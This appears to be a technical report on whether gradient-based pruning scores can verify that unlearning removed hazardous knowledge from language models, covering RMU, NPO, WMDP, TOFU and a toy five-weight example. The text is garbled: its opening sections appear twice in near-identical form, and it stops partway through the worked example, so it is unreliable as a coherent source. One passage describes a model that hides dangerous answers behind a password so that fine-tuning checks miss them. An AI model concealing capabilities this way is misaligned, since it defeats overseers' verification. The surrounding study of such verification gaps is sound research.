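# Whether gradient-based importance scores can verify that unlearning removed a capability

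## What unlearning claims, and how removal differs from suppression

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability or piece of knowledge and keeps the rest. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the early work to privacy law. European rules give people a right to be forgotten, and someone who invokes it after a company has trained a model on their data needs a way to remove that data's influence. Researchers have since applied the same methods to copyrighted novels and, for safety, to knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon.

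The obvious way to show that unlearning worked is to question the model. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) call such checks behavioural and distinguish them from parametric checks, which examine the model's parameters or quantities computed from them. One parametric check borrows from pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that contribute least. Pruning methods give each part an importance score, often computed from gradients, that estimates how much the model's error on some data depends on that part. A verifier can compute the same scores on data about the unwanted capability and examine how unlearning changed the high-scoring weights or the scores themselves. Whether this could establish that the capability is gone depends a good deal on what "gone" means.

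### Weights, data and the retrained reference

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A small language model has a few billion of them. The model passes text through a stack of layers that each multiply and add, then outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The intermediate results in each layer are called activations. Activations change with the input but the weights don't, so whatever the model has learned must be stored in the weights.

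The loss measures how badly the model does on given data. For a language model, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The gradient contains one number per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of a large change.

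Unlearning needs two datasets. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. In the classical setting, both come from the original training data D. The forget set is a subset S of D, and the retain set is the rest of D. The standard of success is then the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without S.

The starting weights and the order of the training examples are random, so retraining twice gives two different models. The formal definition that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work therefore compares probabilities. For any region of possible weights, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that region must match the probability that retraining does, up to a factor e^ε and a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell which procedure produced a model, even by examining all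 its weights. Retraining meets this standard trivially, but it costs far too much for a large language model, so most research concerns cheaper approximations.

### Three ways to unlearn

Gradient ascent is the simplest approximation. It tries to reverse training on the forget set by adding the gradient of the loss to the weights instead of subtracting it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this loss has no upper limit, so the updates stay large even on examples the model already gets wrong. In their experiments, general performance soon fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish.

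Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), shrinks the gradient-ascent update as a forget-set answer becomes less likely. Let r be the probability that the model now gives the answer, divided by the probability before unlearning. NPO minimises (2/β)·log(1 + r^β), averaged over the forget set, where β is a setting above zero. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied, for each example, by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The multiplier is 1 at the start, when r is 1. With β at 1, it falls to about 0.18 when r is 0.1, and it approaches zero as r falls further. On TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors, NPO could make a model forget half of the authors while still producing sensible output.

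Representation misdirection, or RMU, trains on a model's activations instead of its output loss. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) choose one layer and draw a random direction, then fine-tune the model so that hazardous text produces large activations along that direction, which later layers cannot use. A second term in the objective keeps the activations on ordinary text, taken from Wikipedia, close to their original values. The fine-tuning updates only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it.

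The same paper introduced the benchmark on which much of the later argument turns. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, or its near neighbours, so that publishing them does not hand out the dangerous part. Each has four options, which puts blind guessing at 25%. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, and its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it lost a single point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. (The loss was less even than that suggests: accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions dropped sharply.)

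### Removal and suppression

The 32-point drop on the biology questions could reflect either removal or suppression. Removal means the weights no longer hold what the capability needs, so the model would have to learn it again. Suppression means the weights still hold most of the capability, but it no longer shows in the output.

Accuracy cannot distinguish removal from suppression, because it depends only on the model's final output. Li and colleagues took the model's answer to each question to be whichever of the letters A to D had the highest output. Accuracy on this test will be about 25% if the model has nothing left from which to work out the answer, but also if the early layers still work it out and a later layer garbles it. A high loss on the forget set is ambiguous in the same way. Accuracy far *below* 25% would be a bad sign, since a model can hardly avoid the right option so reliably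 without some trace of which option is right.

Li and colleagues knew that accuracy was not enough, so they also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off the activations. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But they also conceded that, because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it from the model". I think this concession matters more than their interpretation of the probe results.

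## What unlearning claims, and how removal differs from suppression

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability or piece of knowledge and keeps the rest. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the early work to privacy law. European rules give people a right to be forgotten, and someone who invokes it after a company has trained a model on their data needs a way to remove that data's influence. Researchers have since applied the same methods to copyrighted novels and, for safety, to knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon.

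After unlearning, developers have to show that it worked. The obvious way is to question the model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods by Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), calls such checks behavioural and distinguishes them from parametric checks, which examine the numbers inside the model or quantities derived from them. One parametric check borrows from pruning, the practice of deleting the parts of a network that contribute least. Pruning methods often use gradients to give each weight an importance score, which estimates how much the model's error on some data depends on that weight. A verifier can compute the same scores on data about the unwanted capability and check how unlearning changed the high-scoring weights or the scores themselves. Whether this could show that the capability is gone depends a good deal on what "gone" means.

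### Weights, data and the retrained reference

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A small language model has a few billion of them. The model passes text through a stack of layers that multiply and add, then outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The intermediate results in each layer are called activations. They change with the input while the weights stay the same, so whatever the model has learned must be stored in the weights.

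The loss measures how badly the model does on given data. For a language model, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient contains one number per weight, the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so it may poorly predict the effect of a large change.

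Unlearning needs a forget set, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. In the classical setting, the forget set S is part of the original training data D, and the retain set is the rest of D. The standard of success is then the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without S.

Training uses random starting weights and a random order of examples, so retraining twice gives two different models. The formal definition that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work therefore compares probabilities. For any region of possible weights, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that region must match the probability that retraining does, up to a factor e^ε and a small allowance δ. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell from a model's weights which procedure had produced it. Retraining meets this standard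 trivially but is far too expensive for a large language model, so most research concerns cheaper approximations.

### Three ways to unlearn

Gradient ascent is the simplest approximation. It adds the gradient of the loss on the forget set to the weights, where training would subtract it, to try to reverse that part of training. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this loss has no upper limit, so the updates stay large even on examples the model already gets wrong. In their experiments, general performance soon fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish.

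Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), shrinks the gradient-ascent update as a forget-set answer becomes less likely. Let r be the model's current probability of giving that answer divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimises (2/β)·log(1 + r^β), averaged over the forget set, where β > 0. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied, for each example, by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). The multiplier starts at 1, when r is 1. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was before unlearning, and it approaches zero as r does. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors, and obtained reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of them.

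Representation misdirection, or RMU, computes its training loss on the model's activations rather than its outputs. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) choose one layer and a random direction, then fine-tune the model so that hazardous text produces large activations along that direction. Later layers have difficulty processing these activations. A second loss term keeps the activations on ordinary text from Wikipedia close to their original values. The fine-tuning updates weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it.

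The same paper introduced a benchmark for testing such methods, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover precursors, components and close neighbours of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them does not reveal the dangerous knowledge itself. Each has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. After Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, though it dropped sharply on MMLU's virology and computer security questions.

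### Removal and suppression

The 32-point drop on the biology questions could reflect either removal or suppression. Removal means the weights no longer hold what the capability needs, so the model would have to learn it again. Suppression means the weights still hold most of the capability, even though it no longer shows in the output.

Chance-level accuracy is consistent with both removal and suppression, because accuracy depends only on the model's final output. Li and colleagues took the model's answer to each question to be whichever of the letters A to D received the highest output. That letter will be right about a quarter of the time whether the model has nothing left from which to work out the answer, or its early layers work out the answer just as before and a later layer garbles it. A high loss on the forget set is ambiguous in the same way. An accuracy far below 25% would be a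 bad sign, since a model can hardly miss the right option that reliably without some trace of which option is right.

Li and colleagues did not rely on accuracy alone. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from the activations, and at every layer these did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as evidence that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But they conceded that, because RMU changes weights in only three layers and leaves the rest as they were, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it from the model". The probe results do not rule this out. A failed probe shows only that a linear classifier cannot read the answer from the activations, and RMU is designed to scramble those activations.

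There is more direct evidence for image classifiers. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests 12 unlearning methods by looking for internal features specific to the forgotten class, then using them to steer the network's activations while it runs. For most of the methods, this restored a large share of the lost recognition without any retraining.

The literature also uses "removal" and "suppression" to describe what a method aims to do. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) reserves removal for methods that target the influence of data on the weights, and suppression for methods that target outputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, also sorts methods by aim and classes gradient ascent as removal. A verifier has to check the outcome, which can differ from the aim. A method can rewrite weights throughout the network in order to remove something and achieve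 only suppression. Removal can also be partial, since a model may lose some of what a capability needs and keep the rest.

### Untraining, and why a capability is the harder target

So far "what the model should lose" has covered two different things, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining and unlearning, by analogy with training and learning. Training reduces the loss on a finite set of examples, in the hope that learning, meaning generalisation, will follow. Untraining undoes the influence of the given examples, S, so its reference is a model trained on everything except S. Unlearning removes a concept or behaviour, so its reference is a model trained without *any* example of it, including examples outside S.

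They illustrate this with a training set of shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. The rest of the data has many circles but hardly any stars, so a model retrained without the forget set still classifies the two circles correctly but gets the star wrong. Perfect untraining should produce the same result. Unlearning the concept "circle or star" should make the model fail on all circles and stars.

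The two goals can therefore require opposite things for the same forget set S. If the model would have handled every example in S correctly without ever seeing it, perfect untraining leaves the weights alone, and accuracy on S should stay high. Unlearning the concept would take a large change to the weights. Finding that the weights barely changed is thus a good sign if the developer's goal was untraining and a very bad one if it was unlearning the concept, so one cannot interpret the result without knowing the goal.

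Dangerous capabilities fall under the second goal, and removing them raises two problems that removing a list of customer records does not. First, the forget set can only be a sample, so the unlearning has to generalise to cases that nobody wrote down. Li and colleagues, for instance, unlearned on biology papers and material from GitHub rather than on the WMDP questions, and relied on the effect carrying over. The second and worse problem is the lack of a reference model retrained without the relevant examples. Researchers mostly start from large pretrained models whose training data they neither control nor know in detail, and the forget set may never have been part of that data, so they cannot identify which examples to leave out. For some general abilities there may be no such examples. Triantafillou and colleagues mention edge detection, which could arise from almost any collection of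 images, and they leave abilities of this kind outside their definition.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Peter Triantafillou, 2026; the untraining paper is by Eleni Triantafillou) classes the WMDP benchmark as unlearning proper and TOFU as closer to untraining. In TOFU, the experimenters teach the model about invented authors by fine-tuning, so they can also produce a retrained reference model. A check that agrees with this reference on TOFU has passed an easier test than WMDP.

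### What a verifier might have to show

Someone who vouches for an unlearned model could be making any of four claims:

1. The model changed.
2. The change concerns the target.
3. The capability is absent.
4. The capability does not return cheaply.

Showing that the model changed is easy but proves little on its own, because any fine-tuning changes a model. A check for change does catch a developer who did nothing or who put a filter in front of an unchanged network. Importance scores bear most directly on the claim that the model changed. Ataee and Triantafillou, who use one such score, describe a large shift in it as "evidence of structural change, not proof that the underlying knowledge was removed".

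Showing that a change is specific to the target requires a comparison. Almost any intervention on virology will look precise when compared with its effect on random encyclopedia articles. Ataee and Triantafillou therefore add text from the same field that the model should retain, and compare the shift there with the shift on the target. This comparison can expose damage like RMU's to ordinary virology questions. A gradient-ascent model that produces gibberish would also fail this test, even though it no longer answers the dangerous questions.

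Showing that a capability is absent means ruling out every way of getting it out of the weights, and each test tries only one. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would force an answer from Yi-34B. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, but after RMU it had still found nothing at 2,500. That is encouraging, but they tried only two questions, and changing the weights might still restore a capability that a search over prompts failed to find.

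A capability that was suppressed rather than removed should return after little training. In a relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned model briefly and measures how much of the lost capability comes back. Training on the forgotten material would also teach it to a model that never had it, so one remedy is to run the same training on such a model and compare. Another is to train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others that do not follow from them. If accuracy rises on these other facts, they must have been in the weights already.

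If a capability returns quickly during fine-tuning, that is strong evidence that it was suppressed, but a slow return is weaker evidence that it was removed, because the knowledge might remain in a form that the fine-tuning doesn't reach. For example, a model might answer dangerous questions only when the prompt contains a password, and fine-tuning without the password might do little to bring the answers back. A tester without the password could then miss the knowledge even though all of it was still there.

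The importance of the claim about return depends on who gets the weights. Li and colleagues excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model, reasoning that a company serving a closed model can always unlearn as the last step before release. They acknowledged that this doesn't prevent relearning in open models, where anyone who downloads the weights can train them further.

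## How pruning scores are computed and turned into a check

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing weights it doesn't need. The direct way to test a weight is to set it to zero, run the data through the network again and see how much the loss rises. Testing every weight this way in a model with seven billion weights takes seven billion runs. Importance scores estimate the rise in loss, or something close to it, with much less computation.

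### Estimating the cost of deleting a weight

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated the rise with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. Take one weight w and hold the others fixed. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to w, and let h be the curvature, the rate at which g itself changes as w changes. If w changes by a small amount d, the loss changes by about g·d + ½·h·d². Deleting the weight means that d = −w, so

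change in loss ≈ −w·g + ½·w²·h

The term −w·g estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero, assuming the slope of the loss stays constant. The term ½·w²·h corrects for changes in the slope along the way. Both terms use derivatives at the weight's current value, so the estimate is least reliable for large weights, which change the most when set to zero.

Deleting several weights at once adds a term w₁·w₂·h₁₂ for each pair, where h₁₂ measures how much a change in one weight alters the gradient of the other. Le Cun and colleagues had a network of only about 2,600 weights for reading handwritten digits, but it had 6.5 million second derivatives. They dropped the pair terms and everything beyond second order, and they assumed that training had converged. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so −w·g disappears, leaving the second-order score, ½·w²·h.

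Dropping the pair terms matters a lot for verification. Suppose a network stores a fact twice, and either copy is enough to produce the answer. Deleting a weight from one copy barely raises the loss, so the weights in both copies get low scores, even though the network couldn't produce the answer if both copies were deleted. A later paper, *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, criticises this simplification. It also argues against the even simpler method of scoring weights by size, because small weights can be necessary for low error.

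Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, kept the straight-line term instead. They wanted to prune a network before training it, when the gradient is not yet zero. They attached a switch c to each weight, so that the network uses c·w, with c = 1 for on and c = 0 for off. Measuring the exact effect of every switch would again take one run per weight, so they let c vary continuously and took the derivative of the loss at c = 1. By the chain rule this derivative is w·g, and one forward and backward pass gives it for all the weights together. The SNIP score is its absolute value:

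SNIP score = |w·g|

*SNIP* also divides each score by the sum of all the scores, a step that *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) leaves out. The division doesn't change the ranking, which is all a pruner needs. A verifier who wants to compare scores before and after unlearning should leave out the division too, because it would hide any change that multiplied every score by the same number.

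Taking the absolute value gives a high score to any weight that strongly affects the loss, including one whose deletion would *lower* the loss. Lee and colleagues wanted this because such a weight may still be useful once training starts. On a forget set, however, a high-scoring weight may impair the capability.

SNIP also ignores curvature, which is a serious omission where the gradient is small. A model fine-tuned until it can recite the TOFU biographies is near a minimum of the loss on them, so its SNIP scores on them are low even before unlearning.

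### Scores that ignore the size of the weight

The gradient magnitude, |g|, estimates the effect of changing a weight by a small fixed amount. It leaves out the weight's value, w, so it is a poor guide to the effect of deletion. A weight that is already almost zero can have a large gradient, even though deleting it would change little. The score is better suited to designing unlearning methods, which mostly make small changes to weights.

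Both |g| and |w·g| normally use the gradient averaged over the data. If one example would push a weight up and another would push it down equally hard, the average is zero and so are both scores. The diagonal empirical Fisher avoids this by squaring each example's gradient before averaging:

diagonal empirical Fisher = average over examples of (gᵢ)²

where gᵢ is the gradient on example i with its given label. This equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance of the gradient across examples. It too leaves out the size of the weight and any interaction between weights.

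The name "empirical Fisher" suggests a closer link to curvature than the quantity has. The true Fisher information also averages squared gradients, but over labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) compares the two for least-squares regression. In that setting, the true Fisher sums the squared sensitivity of each prediction to the weight, and it approaches the curvature as the fit improves. The empirical Fisher multiplies each term by the squared error on that example, so it is zero when the model fits the data perfectly, while the curvature generally is not. The empirical and true Fisher do agree if the model's probabilities match the process that produced the data and there is enough data, but Kunstner and colleagues think this unlikely for large networks.

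### Wiring and error

The same mixture arises in language models. A model's last step is a softmax, which turns one number per token, the logit z_k, into a probability p_k = exp(z_k)/Σ_j exp(z_j). If the correct token is c, the loss is

−log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Differentiating with respect to z_k gives p_k, with 1 subtracted if k is the correct token. Write the label y_k as 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The chain rule then gives the gradient for any weight:

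g = Σ_k (p_k − y_k)·∂z_k/∂w

The factor ∂z_k/∂w measures how strongly the weight affects logit k on this input. The factor p_k − y_k, the predicted probability minus the label, measures the model's current error. SNIP, gradient magnitude and the empirical Fisher all contain both factors, and the score alone doesn't show how much of it comes from each.

With only two possible answers, the gradient for a weight is −(1 − p)·D, where p is the probability of the right answer and D is the weight's effect on the gap between the two logits. The empirical Fisher for one example is the square of this, (1 − p)²·D². Suppose unlearning only added a constant to one logit, which lowered p from 0.99 to 0.5. This score would then rise 2,500-fold for every earlier weight that affects the gap, even though none of those weights had changed.

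Kunstner and colleagues recommend the true Fisher as the safer measure of curvature, and point out that it requires no more computation if a single label is sampled from the model's predictions. In the two-answer case, the true Fisher equals p(1 − p)·D², which rises only about 25-fold in the same example. It does not depend on whether the model is right, but it still varies with the model's confidence.

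This makes it hard to say what scores a successfully unlearned model should have. A model that never had the capability would also get much of the forget set wrong, so there is no reason to expect removal to bring scores near zero. The sensible target is the retrained reference's scores, if there is such a model. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a model gets them on material it answers perfectly.

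The wiring factor can also be misleading, because it depends on everything between the weight and the output. Lee and colleagues warn that very large weights can saturate a unit, so that its output barely changes with its input and the gradients through it carry little information. An unlearning update that saturated one late unit could lower the scores of many earlier weights without changing those weights or whatever they store.

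### How the scores entered unlearning

Researchers first used these scores in unlearning to choose which weights to change. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) computes the gradient magnitude on the forget set at the original weights and builds a mask from the weights above a threshold, usually the median. It then trains the model on forget-set images with random wrong labels and on the retain set as normal, updating only the weights in the mask. *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar mask from squared gradients for already pruned models.

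Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, start from SNIP and add a term for what the model should keep. They consider scaling one weight slightly and then letting the model readjust so that its loss on the retain set is again at a minimum. The score estimates how much the forget loss would change after this readjustment. An exact answer would require inverting the full matrix of second derivatives, so they replace that matrix with a single constant γ for all weights. With g_f for the gradient of the forget loss and g_r for the gradient of the retain loss, the score is proportional to

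w·g_f − (1/γ)·g_r·g_f

The part before the minus sign is the SNIP score with its sign kept. The method ranks weights by the absolute value of the whole expression and updates only the top ones. How much SNIP contributes depends heavily on γ. For TOFU and WMDP, Jia and colleagues set γ to 10⁻⁶, which multiplies the retain term by a million. For a weight of 0.01, that term outweighs the SNIP term once g_r exceeds 10⁻⁸, so the ranking on these benchmarks probably depends more on the product of the two gradients. For unlearning the Harry Potter books, they set γ to 10⁴, which makes the score almost pure SNIP.

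The WAGLE mask clearly helped, mostly with what the model keeps. On WMDP, NPO applied to all the weights left Zephyr-7B answering 68.7% of the hazardous questions wrongly and cut its MMLU accuracy to 37.5%. With the mask, the figures were 70.3% and 50.3%. On TOFU, Jia and colleagues also tried NPO on randomly chosen weights. Their average measure of forgetting was 0.955 for random weights, 0.960 for WAGLE and 0.958 for all weights, so forgetting hardly depended on the scores. But average performance on the material to keep was 0.42 with random weights and 0.62 with WAGLE. When they chose weights by size, the model forgot almost nothing. Because updating random weights produced nearly as much forgetting as WAGLE did, forgetting is poor evidence that the high-scoring weights are where the model held the facts.

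Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, use scores to set the size of each weight's change. They fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model on the forget set alone and record how far each weight moves. Subtracting these movements from the model that has learned everything makes it forget, but also damages what it should keep. They therefore multiply each weight's movement by

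|g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

or by the same ratio with squared gradients. A weight whose forget gradient is three times its retain gradient gets 0.75 of the full edit under the plain ratio and 0.9 under the squared one, so squaring separates the weights more sharply. Cai and colleagues call the squared version a Fisher approximation, but their algorithm squares the gradient after averaging it over the dataset, so opposite examples can still cancel.

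They compute these gradients on the pretrained model, before it has learned either the forget set or the retain set, and report that using the fully trained model instead makes a negligible difference. This is convenient for editing but a problem for verification, because a score that works as well on a model that has not yet learned the facts is unlikely to show where a trained model stores them.

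### Comparing scores before and after

A verifier can build a check from these scores in at least four ways. None involves training the unlearned model, so none can directly support the claim that a small amount of training would not restore the capability.

The simplest check compares scores on the forget set before and after unlearning. The verifier takes a fixed sample of forget-set text, computes a score for every weight in the original model and in the unlearned model, and measures the distance between the two lists of scores. Ataee and Triantafillou do this with the diagonal empirical Fisher, on the main attention and feed-forward matrices in every layer. They divide the distance by the norm of the original model's list to get a percentage, and average over three random samples of 200 texts.

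This distance can support the claim that the model changed. Any change that alters the gradients on the forget set affects it, even a change to weights outside the scored matrices, because each gradient depends on the rest of the network. The verifier therefore cannot use it to identify which weights changed. The distance also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the scores rose or fell.

The check does find methods that did very little. In Ataee and Triantafillou's tests on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP, three methods shifted the forget-set scores by less than 0.1%, while RMU shifted them by 7%. They class a method as doing nothing if it shifts the scores by less than 1.5% on every set of text. One of the three methods in that class, Obliviate, still raised the model's perplexity on general text by 70%. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so higher means worse prediction.) The threshold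 can therefore miss a change that users would notice.

Replacing the Fisher with curvature introduces noise. Ataee and Triantafillou estimate the curvature by perturbing all the weights in random directions, and they report shifts of about 22% on the forget set for the same three methods. The Fisher scores barely change, so much of this shift is probably sampling error. A verifier could check by running the estimate twice on the original model and comparing the results.

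### Checking whether the top weights moved

Alternatively, the verifier can score the original model's weights on the forget set before unlearning, record the top few per cent, and measure how much each of them has changed afterwards. The verifier should compare these changes with those in an equal number of other weights from the same layers, since some layers may change more than others for unrelated reasons.

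If the listed weights moved, the model changed. If they moved much more than the comparison group, that is some evidence that the change concerns the target. The check detects only direct edits to the listed weights, so it misses any edit elsewhere that blocks their effect. It also does not show whether a movement destroyed anything.

A positive result can also follow from the way the unlearning method works. A step of plain gradient ascent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the weights with the largest gradients move furthest whether or not the model loses the capability. SalUn can move only the weights in its mask, so it would pass a test based on that mask by construction. The result also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, which effectively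 cancels the size of the gradient, as Kunstner and colleagues note. Under Adam, high-scoring and low-scoring weights may therefore move about equally far, even with the same unlearning loss.

A negative result is more informative. RMU, for instance, changes weights in only three layers, so any top-scoring weights elsewhere keep their original values and whatever they stored. Finding many such weights would be good evidence that the capability was not removed, provided the scores had identified the right weights.

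### Comparing the target with its neighbours

The verifier can also test whether a change concerns the target by repeating the before-and-after comparison on related text whose content the model should retain. Ataee and Triantafillou subtract the shift on that text from the shift on the forget set and call the result the adjacency gap. A clearly positive gap is evidence that the change concerns the target. The gap detects changes anywhere in the network that alter the gradients on the target more than those on the related text.

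For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on the related text and 0.24% on general text from Wikipedia. Ataee and Triantafillou class RMU as partially localized because the shift was larger on the forget set than on the related text. But the difference is only about one percentage point, and the 95% interval for the related text is ±1.19 points. They class Adaptive-RMU, a variant, as causing collateral damage, with shifts of 6.43% on the forget set and 6.62% on the related text. The data hardly justify putting the two methods in different classes.

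The scores also depend on the model's error, which is a problem because unlearning aims to make the model worse on the forget set than on related text. The factor p_k − y_k should therefore grow more on the forget set, even if most weights still affect the output as they did before. Suppression that precisely targets the forget set could produce a large positive gap without removing the capability. So the gap indicates where unlearning had an effect, but it doesn't support the claim that the capability is absent.

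### Deleting the top weights

The remaining option is to delete the weights and measure the effect, which the scores only estimate. The verifier scores the weights on the forget set, sets the highest-scoring ones to zero, and measures performance on the forget and retain sets. A second run should delete the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same layers for comparison, because a network that loses enough weights will fail at everything.

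Deleting the highest-scoring weights from the original model tests an assumption behind all the other checks, that high-scoring weights matter to the capability. If deleting them hurts performance on the forget set no more than random deletion does, there is little point in tracking their scores. Le Cun and colleagues ran a similar test but deleted the *lowest*-scoring weights first. Their formula predicted the rise in error well until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30% of the network. Random deletion raised the error so much more that they could not plot it on the same scale.

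Their success is only partly reassuring for a verifier, who wants to delete the highest-scoring weights. They found that the prediction failed once more than 30% of the weights were deleted, because the neglected pair terms grew and larger weights made the higher-order terms matter. The highest-scoring weights are likely to include many large ones from the start. Deleting weights measures their combined effect exactly, including interactions the scores leave out, but the scores still determine which weights the verifier tries. If the model holds a second copy of the knowledge in low-scoring weights, the test can miss it.

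In the unlearned model, the verifier would look for changes that make the capability depend on different weights or that suppress it. If accuracy on the forget set is already at chance, deleting more weights can hardly lower it, so an unchanged result supports the claim that the capability is gone only as one more failed attempt to elicit it. A rise in accuracy would be strong evidence against that claim, because setting weights to zero adds no new facts.

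Wang and colleagues give one example of such a return. They asked an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B for the name of an invented TOFU author born in Baghdad, and it gave a wrong name. After they pruned the model, it gave the right one. This is only one question, and the pruning did not target weights with high scores on the forget set. They explain the result by saying that pruning leaves fewer weights for unlearning to adjust. That makes sense when pruning comes before unlearning, but it does not explain why an answer would return when pruning comes after. Suppression is a better explanation, because pruning may have disabled whatever was blocking the answer. A verifier who deletes weights should therefore test for recovered answers as well as for damage.

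## A worked example: scores at zero while the knowledge remains

In a model with billions of weights, nobody knows for certain whether a fact is still there, so it is hard to tell when a score is misleading. The network below has only five weights, so we can read off everything it contains. It is an untrained example constructed for this report, and its numbers come from arithmetic.

### Two ways to forget four facts

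The network stores four facts, each the answer to a yes-or-no question, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Fact i has its own weight aᵢ, and all four facts share one more weight, the gate g. (Here g means the gate, not a gradient.) For question i the network outputs g·aᵢ. If the right answer is yᵢ, the logistic loss, again minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability, is

log(1 + exp(−yᵢ·g·aᵢ))

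After training, g is 1 and each aᵢ is 4 or −4, with the same sign as yᵢ, so the model assigns each right answer a probability of 0.982. The forget set contains all four facts, and there is no retain set.

One way to unlearn the facts is to close the gate by setting g to 0 and leaving every aᵢ unchanged. Another is to erase the facts by setting every aᵢ to 0 and leaving g at 1. Either way, the output is 0 on every question and the right answer gets 50% probability. The two networks compute the same function, so asking questions can't distinguish them.

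Closing the gate suppresses the knowledge, since the signs of the aᵢ still give all four answers and resetting g alone would make the model output them again. Erasing the facts removes it, because the one weight left, g = 1, would be the same whatever the right answers had been.

| | Trained | Gate closed | Facts erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Size of each aᵢ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability of the right answer | 98.2% | 50% | 50% |
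| SNIP score of g | 0.072 | 0 | 0 |
| SNIP score of each aᵢ | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| Empirical Fisher of g | 0.0052 | 4 | 0 |
| Empirical Fisher of each aᵢ | 0.00008 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Empirical Fisher, all five weights | 0.0055 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Fact 1 after one training step on it | | 98.2% | 56% |
| Facts 2 to 4 after the same step | | 98.2% | 50% |

The scores follow from two gradients. On question i, the size of the gradient is the prediction error times g for aᵢ, and the prediction error times aᵢ for the gate. The error is 0.018 after training and 0.5 after either kind of unlearning. Each aᵢ affects only one question in four, so averaging over the questions divides its gradient, or its squared gradient, by four.

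### Why every SNIP score is zero

In the closed-gate network each aᵢ is still 4 or −4, but its gradient is zero, because its only route to the output runs through a weight of zero. The gate does have a gradient, of size 2, but the gate itself is zero. In the erased network it is the other way round: each aᵢ has a gradient and no size, and the gate has size and no gradient. The SNIP score multiplies weight by gradient, so it is zero for all five weights in both networks. (These are the scores before normalisation. The division that Lee and colleagues add would be zero by zero.)

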